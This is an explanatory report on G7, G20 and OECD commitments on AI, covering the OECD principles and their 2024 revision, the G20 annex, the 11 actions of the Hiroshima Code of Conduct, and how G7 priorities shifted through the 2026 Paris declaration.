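# G7 and G20 commitments on AI safety, human control and sustainability: from the OECD principles to the Hiroshima Process and after

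## What are the OECD AI principles, and what kind of promise does a summit make?

The OECD AI Principles are ten non-binding standards for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). They form the core of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted on 22 May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024. Two informal groups of governments, the G7 and the G20, have based most of their own AI statements on these principles. The statements, none of which is law, deal with safety, human control, environmental impact and public trust.

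### Who belongs, and who writes the text

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The G7 has no treaty and no permanent secretariat. The G20 includes those seven countries, twelve others (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey), the EU and, since 2023, the African Union.

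The OECD is a more formal body than the G7 or G20, with a founding convention, a permanent staff and a Council that can adopt legal instruments. Its 38 members include every G7 country but only eleven of the nineteen countries in the G20. The other eight are China, India, Russia, Brazil, Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

G20 members decide by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out of a declaration by refusing to accept it. Whether anything then happens depends on each state's political will, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Each leader has a negotiator, called a sherpa, who works on the agenda and the wording all year. The Center for Global Development (2025), another think tank, complains that senior officials waste weeks on text of little effect. The complaint has some merit, but an adopted sentence at least shows that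 the United States, China and Russia did not object to it strongly enough to block it.

With no permanent staff to keep the agenda steady, the group depends heavily on its presidency, the member that chairs it for a year. The presidency picks the topics, hosts the meetings, drafts the texts and sends the invitations. The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 (New India Abroad, *US says it will use G20 presidency to focus on economic growth*, 2025). It removed climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability from the agenda, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *The G20*, a guide from the South African Institute of International Affairs, lists four remaining working groups: on trade, on growth and deregulation, on innovation, and on energy abundance.

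The American government also decided who could attend. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in December 2025 that South Africa would not be invited during the US presidency. France objected that South Africa was a full member, and the South African finance minister spoke of taking "a holiday from the G20" until the British presidency that follows, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion*. As of 30 October 2026, the list for the leaders' summit in Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December, still excluded South Africa and included Poland, The Rio Times reported in *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The G20 has no charter under which South Africa could appeal.

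Summit texts come at two levels. Heads of government agree a leaders' declaration, which covers subjects from trade to health and may give AI only a sentence or two. Ministers responsible for one subject agree a ministerial declaration, often weeks or months earlier, which contains most of the detail. The two have equal legal status, but a leaders' declaration carries more political weight because heads of government can give orders to every ministry at home.

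### What "politically binding" means

OECD governments can bind themselves when they want to. A Decision of the OECD Council is legally binding on every member that did not abstain. For AI they chose a Recommendation, which creates no legal duty. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment", with an expectation that adherents will do their best to carry it out. (Adherents are the OECD's members plus any outside countries that have signed up.)

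This is roughly what diplomats mean by "politically binding". A government gives its word to other governments and accepts that they may criticize it, publicly or in private, if it does nothing. No court can order it to comply, and no authority can fine it. A company or citizen harmed by the failure has no claim under the text.

Like the OECD's AI Recommendation, a G7 or G20 declaration has no legal force, but it comes with less provision for follow-up. *Group of Twenty*, the German government's guide to the 2017 Hamburg summit, describes the G20 as an informal forum that takes no decisions with direct legal impact. The OECD Council has ordered one of its committees to report on how adherents are implementing the AI Recommendation, within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. Summit leaders can ask for follow-up too, but it isn't automatic, and the next presidency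 may have other interests.

No judge will interpret a declaration, so the strength of each statement depends on its verb. "We commit to" is a promise to act in a certain way. "We support" and "we welcome" express approval, often of a document somebody else wrote. "We take note of" means little more than that the signatories know something exists.

### The definitions and the ten principles

The OECD currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input what output to produce, for example a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

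AI actors are the people and organisations that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, which runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and operation to retirement. They include the laboratories that train models, but also, for example, a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool it bought. The hospital's patients are "stakeholders", a wider class that includes everyone a system involves or affects.

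Five of the ten principles concern values, and the OECD addresses them to AI actors or to stakeholders generally:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (1.1): stakeholders should steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet, including less inequality and the protection of nature.
- The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them (1.2): AI actors should respect these throughout the lifecycle and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
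- Transparency and explainability (1.3): people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety (1.4): systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
- Accountability (1.5): AI actors should answer for how their systems function, keep records that allow others to trace decisions, and manage risk at every phase.

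The other five are recommendations for governments to invest in AI research and development (2.1), foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing and connectivity (2.2), shape governance that works across borders and leaves room for experiment (2.3), prepare workers for a changing labour market (2.4) and co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and ways of measuring progress (2.5).

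Almost every sentence of the principles contains "should", and many also contain "as appropriate" or "consistent with the state of the art". In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) reported that adherents' main difficulty was turning such high-level values into practical measures, and several governments told it that the principles might not be enough without regulation. The same review counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. These figures are good evidence that governments acted, but weaker evidence that they acted because of the principles, since AI itself drew widespread attention in the same years.

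### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The Council replaced the Recommendation's definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, and amended the principles and recommendations at a meeting of ministers on 3 May 2024. The table compares the 2019 wording with the wording now in force.

| Subject | 2019 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI system: objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
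| AI system: outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Environment (1.1) | "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" | the same aims, plus "environmental sustainability" |
| Human oversight (1.2) | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
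| Misuse (1.2) | no mention under this principle | safeguards against "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" |
| Disinformation (1.2) | no mention | "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI", while respecting freedom of expression |
| Explanations (1.3) | "plain and easy-to-understand information" for people contesting a harmful outcome | the same for everyone affected, with data sources added, but only "where feasible and useful" |
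| Safety (1.4) | no "unreasonable safety risk" | no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| Override and shutdown (1.4) | no mention | harmful or misbehaving systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |
| Information integrity (1.4) | no mention | mechanisms "to bolster information integrity", where technically feasible |
| Risks to manage (1.4, now 1.5) | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | "harmful bias, human rights including safety, security, and privacy", plus labour and intellectual property rights |

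A review was due anyway, because the Council had asked in 2019 for a report within five years. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, shaped that review. The 2019 definition of an AI system did not clearly cover chatbots, whose output is not quite a prediction or a decision, so the revised definition added "content". It also dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives", because a system that learns from examples may work towards an objective that nobody wrote down.

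The OECD explained its 2024 changes principle by principle. It attributed the passages on disinformation and information integrity to increasingly convincing synthetic content and the threat to elections and public debate, a concern the G7 had also raised in 2023. It added misuse because people can use adaptable systems for tasks their designers never planned for. The review traced the override clause to discussions of humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023.

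The review covered AI's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions and hardware disposal, and concluded that the principle should be read as favouring energy-efficient designs. But it proposed only what it called a minor addition to the text. Principle 1.1 gained "environmental sustainability" as a goal, and recommendation 2.2 gained the word "sustainable" to describe the digital ecosystem that governments should foster. Neither passage mentions AI's own environmental footprint.

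The other edits were smaller, but some of them matter. The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because it had come to think that they apply to all the values, not only safety. AI actors now have to practise "responsible business conduct", which includes working with their suppliers and users on risk. The OECD also added open science and open-source tools to what it recommends governments fund, and social protection to the support it recommends for workers who lose their jobs.

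The revision tightened some parts of the principles but loosened part of the provision on explanations. Under the 2019 text, a person contesting a harmful outcome was to get a plain account of the factors and logic behind it. The new text extends plain explanations to everyone affected, but lets AI actors leave them out where they are not feasible or useful. This exception is considerable for the largest models, because even their developers only partly understand how they work.

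### How the G20 took over the principles

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. On 9 June, eighteen days after the OECD Council adopted its AI principles, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba and attached "G20 AI Principles" to their statement (G20, 2019). *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' own account, describes this as the first time the G20 had agreed on principles for AI.

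The annex reproduces the five values-based principles and the five recommendations to governments almost word for word, but the ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the principles and "takes note of" the recommendations. They gave no reason, though a likely one is that the recommendations concern what a state does with its own budget, regulators and labour market, and governments guard their own freedom more closely than that of AI developers. In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20's digital ministers supported both sections and each undertook to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", according to the text reprinted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*.

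The G20 annex omits some parts of the OECD Recommendation. It contains no definitions, although it uses the terms "AI systems" and "AI actors". It also lacks the OECD's procedure for adherence and its instruction to report on implementation.

In their Osaka declaration of 29 June, as reproduced in the document database The World and Japan (2019), the G20 leaders "commit to a human-centered approach to AI" and "welcome" the G20 AI Principles, which they call non-binding. They therefore committed to the approach, which is vague, but only welcomed the principles, which are at least fairly specific. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that catalogues summit promises, lists the sentence as commitment 2019-22 and puts the half about the principles in square brackets, apparently as context for the promise. Even the OECD's 2024 review blurs the distinction, saying that the leaders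 had "endorsed" the principles.

The Osaka summit still won the principles support that the OECD could not have secured alone. Of the eight G20 countries outside the organisation, only Argentina and Brazil had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had instead backed the principles through the G20 text, including the clause on "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Beijing and Washington are unlikely to have understood those words in the same way, but later presidencies could, without reopening the argument, reaffirm a text that every member had already accepted.

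The G20 annex copied the OECD principles as they stood in 2019, and the OECD's 2024 revision did not change it. The annex still refers to "human determination", where the OECD text now refers to "human agency and oversight", and it has no clause about overriding or shutting down a system. A country that backed the principles only through the annex did not thereby accept the newer safety language.

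### The main texts, 2016 to 2026

The two OECD decisions are in the table for orientation.

| Date | Who agreed it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | G20 leaders, Hangzhou | Opened the group's work on the digital economy |
| June 2018 | G7 leaders, Charlevoix | Issued a "Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Council | Adopted the Recommendation on AI |
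| 9 June 2019 | G20 ministers, Tsukuba | Annexed the G20 AI Principles |
| 29 June 2019 | G20 leaders, Osaka | Welcomed the G20 AI Principles |
| July 2020 | G20 digital ministers | Supported both sections of the principles |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders, Hiroshima | Began the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI |
| September 2023 | G20 leaders, New Delhi | Reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles |
| December 2023 | G7 leaders | Endorsed the Hiroshima framework, including a voluntary code of conduct for developers |
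| 3 May 2024 | OECD Council | Revised the principles |
| June 2025 | G7 leaders, Kananaskis | Issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" |
| November 2025 | G20 leaders, Johannesburg | Adopted a declaration with the United States absent |
| 2 September 2026 | G20 ministers | Adopted the Carolina Principles, on regulating emerging technologies |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders, Miami | Summit still to come |

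## What does the Hiroshima Process ask of AI developers, and what does it add to the OECD principles?

The OECD principles apply to every AI system and to everyone who builds or runs one. In 2023 the G7 wrote narrower standards for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. The main document is the Hiroshima Code, a voluntary list of 11 actions. It gives far more detail than the OECD principles on which dangers to test for, what to publish and how to protect a model from theft. But it sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back.

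### How the Process arose

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. In their communiqué, part of which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they told ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" and to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. They suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use. Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models appear in the finished Code but were not among these topics.

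The work began with a questionnaire about generative AI that the OECD sent to the G7 governments. The OECD published the results in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it describes as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The governments' main worries were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety.

Meanwhile, the American government was dealing with AI companies directly. In July, several made eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the same document, the administration promised that the United States would work with its allies on an international code of conduct.

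On 7 September the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) published a draft list of ten principles for developers. Ten of the Code's eventual 11 headings are recognisable in it. The missing one concerns data and intellectual property, which the ministers said they were still considering. They also broadened several of the others over the next seven weeks. For example, the draft covered safety measures "prior to deployment", while the final heading covers the whole lifecycle. The final text also adds misuse and incident reporting.

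The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the finished principles and the Code on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened. They called on developers to commit to the Code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers completed it by videoconference on 1 December.

### The four parts of the framework

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists four elements of the Hiroshima Process in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023): the OECD's report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the Hiroshima Code and project-based cooperation. The OECD report analyses risks and opportunities and sets out no actions for developers.

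The 11 guiding principles issued in October are for developers. In December the G7 (2023) extended them to all AI actors, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth, on responsible use. Under the twelfth, a business that only uses an advanced system should improve its own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and share information about emerging risks. The ministers specified that people who use open-source systems are not exempt.

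Project cooperation consists of research and competitions, among them the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI. The OECD, UNESCO and the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) supported this contest for ideas to counter disinformation. The ministers hoped such projects would help evaluate ways to authenticate and label AI-generated content.

The Code has the same 11 headings as the guiding principles but gives more instructions under most of them. For example, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* recommends testing in its first principle without naming any particular danger, while the Code lists seven. The Code is weaker on training data. The principles recommend "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the Code only includes transparency among the measures a developer "could"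 take.

### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* uses wording of varying strength. Developers "commit to" a few things, "should" do many more, and "are encouraged to" do the rest. The word "commit" is odd because governments wrote the Code and it binds no company. The ministers planned a website to list organisations that had committed to the Code, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) observes that companies have not signed on to the Code as they have to some national commitments. Under the Code, the effort developers put into each of the 11 actions should match the risk.

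**Action 1**, the longest in the Code, asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. They should test in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, and document the tests. They should also try to keep a record of datasets, processes and decisions. The G7 is fairly specific about method, but it sets no minimum amount of testing and doesn't explain who counts as independent.

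Under **Action 2**, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and respond appropriately. The action sets no deadline for fixing problems. The G7 also encourages developers to document incidents and to consider rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

**Action 3** is to publish a transparency report for each significant new release. The report should cover, for example, safety evaluations, the system's abilities and limits, its effects on society and red-teaming results. This is the easiest action to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a report exists. The quality of a report is harder to judge because the listed contents are only examples. The term "significant" is also undefined.

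**Action 4** is to share information with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society at every stage of the AI lifecycle. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that work on common safety standards. They may protect their intellectual property when they share information. The G7 does not define an incident or name an authority to receive reports.

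Under **Action 5**, a developer should have risk management policies, disclose them, update them regularly and train its staff to follow them. It should also disclose, where appropriate, its privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. The action is clear about which policies a developer should have but leaves almost all of their content to the developer.

**Action 6** is to invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats across the AI lifecycle, including before release. Its instructions are among the most practical in the Code: developers should limit access to the model, store it securely, manage vulnerabilities and review their security measures regularly.

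**Action 7** is to help people recognise AI-generated content. Developers should attach a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or a provenance record that identifies the service or model, but not the user. They should also try to offer a tool for checking whether content came from their system. Developers must have these features working by the time the public can use the system. These measures apply only "where technically feasible".

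**Action 8** covers research on safety, security and societal risks, and isn't tied to a particular stage. Developers "commit to" conducting, collaborating on or investing in this research, on subjects that include bias, privacy and the protection of children. One clause also mentions climate impacts. The action sets no budget or share of spending, so a company with one small project could say that it takes part.

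**Action 9** is to prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably climate, health and education. Developers should also support digital literacy and consult community groups about what is needed. This is the vaguest action, since most large AI companies could claim to have done it by pointing to a medical or educational product.

**Action 10** encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. These standards could cover watermarks, cybersecurity, public reporting and testing methods. Common testing methods would make results comparable between companies, but the Code does not name any standards or set a deadline for them.

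**Action 11** mostly concerns the period before and during training. The G7 encourages developers to check the quality of training data, reduce harmful bias and respect privacy and copyright. For example, developers might train or fine-tune a model not to reveal confidential data. The action uses "should" only for complying with applicable law, which organisations must already do.

### How the actions compare with the OECD principles

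The table compares the Code with the 2019 wording of the OECD principles, because that wording was in force when the G7 wrote the Code. Risk management was then still part of principle 1.4, on safety. "More specific" means that the OECD principles had the same aim but gave less detailed instructions, and "addition" means that the 2019 principles contained no comparable request to developers.

| Action | Closest OECD principle (2019) | Relation | Main change |
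|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for risks and reduce them | 1.4, safety | More specific, with an addition | Internal and external tests; the named catastrophic risks are new |
| 2. Monitor after release | 1.4, safety | More specific | Incidents, misuse and rewards for reporting flaws |
| 3. Report publicly | 1.3, transparency | More specific | A report for each significant release |
| 4. Share information | 2.5, co-operation (for governments) | Addition | Developers share dangerous capabilities and incidents |
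| 5. Adopt risk policies | 1.4, safety; 1.5, accountability | More specific | Disclosure of policies and training of staff |
| 6. Secure the system | 1.4, safety | More specific, with an addition | Protection of model weights is new |
| 7. Authenticate content | 1.3, transparency (in part) | Addition | Watermarks, provenance and detection tools |
| 8. Research risks | 2.1, research (for governments) | More specific | Developers do or fund the research themselves |
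| 9. Address global challenges | 1.1, inclusive growth and sustainability | Restatement | Climate, health and education as examples |
| 10. Develop standards | 2.5, co-operation (for governments) | Restatement | The same aim, now put to developers |
| 11. Protect data and rights | 1.2, human-centred values; 1.4, safety | More specific, with an addition | Measures for training data; intellectual property is new |

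Much of the difference between the Hiroshima Process and the OECD principles is in whom they address. The OECD had asked governments to act on research, shared knowledge and standards, and the G7 asked AI companies to do the same. This made sense because by 2023 these companies had most of the models, the computing power and the information about what the models could do.

The Code is also narrower than the OECD principles in some respects. None of its 11 actions gives people harmed by an AI decision a chance to challenge it, as principle 1.3 does. The Code also leaves out reducing inequality, which is an aim of principle 1.1. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) notes that neither the Code nor the guiding principles mention gender, although principle 1.1 does. The G7 has not withdrawn these commitments, since it presents the Code as building on the OECD principles, but a company that uses only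 the Code as its checklist will miss them.

### The named risks

The risks that the OECD had listed in 2019 were familiar ones, such as bias and loss of privacy. Under action 1, developers "commit to devote attention" to a much more alarming list:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the possibility that an AI system makes them easier for non-state groups to develop or obtain.
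- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.
- Harm to health or safety, including through a system that uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure.
- Models that copy themselves or train other models.
- Harm to individuals, communities or society, such as bias and breaches of privacy law.
- Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation.
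- A chain reaction with effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

This list changes what a competent evaluation has to cover. A developer could apply the OECD's risk principle by checking a chatbot for biased answers and leaks of personal data. To follow the Code, it should also consider whether the chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, which takes different experts and much more secure testing. The obligation is still modest, because "devote attention" could mean anything from one meeting to a month of experiments, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets a developer skip risks it considers irrelevant.

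The chain-reaction item comes closest to describing a catastrophe. It covers failures that spread, such as an error in one system that disables others that depend on it. But the largest place it mentions is a city, so it covers national or worldwide disasters only if one reads "an entire domain activity" broadly, to mean all of banking, for example.

### The protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who copies the file containing them and has suitable computers can run the model. A thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests and use it where the developer cannot see. A single theft can therefore undo much of the work under actions 1 and 2.

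The 2019 OECD principles asked for secure systems but did not mention model weights. Under action 6, developers should store and handle them in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". They should also run a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who intends to sell a model. The G7 asks that this programme be consistent with the protection developers give their most valuable trade secrets. This standard is practical, but it depends on how well each company already protects its secrets, so a company with careless security everywhere could meet it.

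The action also does not rule out publishing weights on purpose, since it aims to reduce only "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access". After publication, however, the company cannot recall the model and sees little of what people do with it. This makes monitoring under action 2 very difficult, a conflict the Code does not discuss.

### Where the additions came from

Most of the new material closely follows the American commitments of July 2023. Both texts note that cyber capabilities may also have "useful defensive applications". Both compare insider-threat programmes with the protection of trade secrets, and both call for provenance data that identifies the model but not the user. The White House had published its version three months earlier and had announced that it wanted an international code, so there is little doubt that the G7 borrowed from the White House. Inflection AI's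 *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* supported the Code partly because it would extend the White House commitments beyond the United States.

The G7 widened the American text by adding nuclear risks, risks to critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democracy, and the risk of one event setting off a chain reaction. It also stopped limiting watermarking to audio and visual content, so the provision now includes written content, which is harder to watermark reliably.

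The G7 loosened the wording elsewhere. The American companies committed to offering bounties or prizes for reporting flaws, or to including AI in their existing bounty schemes. The G7 only encourages developers to consider such schemes. The companies' commitments covered generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Code has no comparable rule about which models it covers.

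The OECD's 2024 revision closed part of the gap, but it did not add model weights, named weapons or a report for each release.

### A test case: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in source code and writes programs to exploit them, and wants to release it next month. Software makers could use the model to fix their products, but criminals could use it to break into them.

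A developer must first decide whether the Code applies. The G7's definition is circular, since it defines "advanced AI systems" as "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). A leading laboratory with a new flagship model could hardly deny that the Code covered it. But a small security firm that had adapted somebody else's year-old model might reasonably conclude that the Code did not apply, even if its product found more flaws than the laboratory's model did.

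If the company accepts the Code, much of what it should do is clear. Before release, it should test the model's offensive capabilities, because the G7 names that risk, and it should include outside testers. It should also keep records of the tests, secure the weights, publish a transparency report and watch for misuse after release.

Suppose outside testers with little training use the model to break into a copy of a hospital's network. The company should reduce the risk, but the Code doesn't settle by how much. The company could find support in it for releasing the model to everyone with some filters, offering it only to vetted security firms, or cancelling it. Even the first option has support, since the G7 accepts that cyber capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system".

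The preamble does contain something like a limit, since it says organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" or "promote criminal misuse". But the company decides what is substantial, and a tool for finding flaws does not promote crime merely because criminals can use it. The guiding principles, which the G7 issued on the same day, use "enable" instead of "promote", which would have covered this model much more easily.

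The Code also leaves the timetable to the company. It sets no minimum period for testing and no deadline for publishing the transparency report. If a criminal group starts using the model after release, the company should take "appropriate action" and share information with public authorities "as appropriate", but the Code sets no deadline for either.

Two further problems are specific to this kind of model. A full account of the red-teaming could show attackers how to use the model, so the company has to decide how much to publish. The American commitments made an exception for details that would be irresponsible to disclose, whereas the Code simply lists the results among the things a report should include. The model will also have found flaws in other companies' software during testing. The Code's provisions on vulnerabilities cover the AI system and the developer's own security, but not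 warning those companies.

### Why the Code has no thresholds

A threshold would have told the company in this example when to stop. In May 2024, seven months after the G7 issued the Code, companies agreed to something closer to a threshold at the AI Seoul Summit, a separate international meeting. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the twenty signatories promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The companies choose the levels themselves, and eight of the twenty had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it has published, and the Hiroshima Code does not ask companies to publish one.

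The G7 had reasons to be vague. Its members were regulating AI in different ways. The EU was completing a binding law, while the American government was relying largely on voluntary promises. The Code allows each jurisdiction to carry out the actions in its own way, and the G7 offered it for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Agreeing on a numerical limit would probably have taken much longer than the five months between the Hiroshima summit and the finished text.

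This flexibility has had some benefit. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compared the Code with AI rules in the G7 countries and found them highly compatible, which should make it easier for a developer to follow several of them at once. But it also recommended a common vocabulary, stronger frameworks for managing risk and specific means of redress for people whom AI harms. A general text is also more easily compatible with other rules, so the finding doesn't show that the Code is demanding enough.

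The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, still presents the 2023 text. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), runs to March 2026 and includes a reporting framework and an action plan, but no revision of the Code.

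Because the G7 left "advanced" undefined, the Hiroshima Process covers the most advanced systems of 2026 without any amendment. But a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may no longer qualify, even though it is just as capable of causing harm as it was then.

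## How have the G7's AI commitments changed since Hiroshima?

Since 2023 the G7 has changed its AI priorities several times but kept the text of the Hiroshima Code. Italy's 2024 presidency mostly continued the Hiroshima Process, while Canada's in 2025 focused on AI for economic growth. France began 2026 with much the same focus as Canada. Then a dispute over access to American models dominated the AI talks at the Evian summit, and by October ministers were discussing how people might lose control of AI systems. None of these presidencies added to the Code's guidance for developers on dangerous capabilities.

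### Italy and Canada, 2024 and 2025

The G7 ministers for industry, technology and digital affairs met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. In their declaration, the ministers of the G7 (2024) praised the results of Japan's presidency, but most of their new work concerned the economy. The British government's summary, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), lists a report on what helps and hinders companies in adopting AI, and co-operation on quantum technology, semiconductors and communications networks.

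The leaders met in Apulia that June. Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, told them that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In their communiqué, the leaders backed a way to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code, and this became the OECD-run reporting framework. They also asked labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work. Italy launched an AI Hub for Sustainable Development to speed up AI adoption in Africa.

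The next summit, at Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, was more difficult. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) recalls that President Trump left halfway through and that Canada issued a chair's summary instead of a joint text. The leaders did agree on several short statements, including "AI for Prosperity". In the passages quoted by the G7 Research Group, they asked ministers to explore investments that would speed up the use of AI in the public sector, and to deliver a workplan on AI and energy by the end of the year. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders also promised to promote AI skills in the energy sector.

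Digital commitments made up 47% of the total in the Kananaskis declarations, according to the G7 Research Group's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). But few of the commitments on AI concerned its dangers. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 summit missed an opportunity for progress on global AI governance* described a broad retreat and suggested that the speed of AI progress might explain it, since countries were competing to extract value from the technology. The change of government in Washington is at least as likely a reason.

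Ministers continued on the same course in Montreal on 8 and 9 December 2025. They wrote that they had met to advance "economic competitiveness and prosperity" (G7, 2025). Another British summary, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025), groups their commitments under four headings: AI for growth, quantum technologies, a resilient and competitive digital economy, and supply chain security. The ministers also issued a plan to spread the use of AI among small businesses, with steps that companies, business associations and governments could take.

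### How "safe" became "responsible"

In 2023 the G7 described the aim of the Hiroshima Process as "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". By December 2025, ministers were instead writing of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI in the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which concerns a plan for small businesses. They used the same three words in Paris in May 2026, and the part of the Paris declaration headed "Promoting Secure AI" does not contain the word "safe" or "safety".

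The old phrase already included "secure", so the G7 in effect replaced "safe" with "responsible". A safe system does not cause unacceptable harm, whatever its developers intended, while "responsible" describes the developers' conduct. Under the new wording, a company that follows every reasonable procedure has arguably done what the G7 wants, even if the model it releases does damage.

Some of this followed a wider fashion for dropping the word "safety". The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. British officials still seem to think in the older terms, however. Their summary of the Paris text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists the ministers' first set of commitments under "AI safety".

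The change of adjectives would matter less if the G7 had gone on naming the same dangers, but it did not.

### The Paris declaration of 29 May 2026

France's digital ministerial had four priorities: secure AI, business adoption of AI, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, American reservations made the text on resilience and resource efficiency less ambitious about data centres.

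The G7 ministers (2026) distinguished AI risks that arise from the systems, through design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, from those that arise from malicious people, who might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Elsewhere in the declaration, they added AI-generated content that deceives or defrauds people, and several harms to children. The table compares these risks with the list under action 1 of the Hiroshima Code.

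| Danger | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Paris declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Named | Named |
| Nuclear weapons | Named | Not named |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Named | Not named |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | Named | Not named |
| A chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity | Named | Not named |
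| Disinformation and threats to democracy | Named | Only deceptive or fraudulent synthetic content |
| Design flaws | Not named | Named |
| Sexual deepfakes and manipulative chatbots that harm children | Not named | Named |

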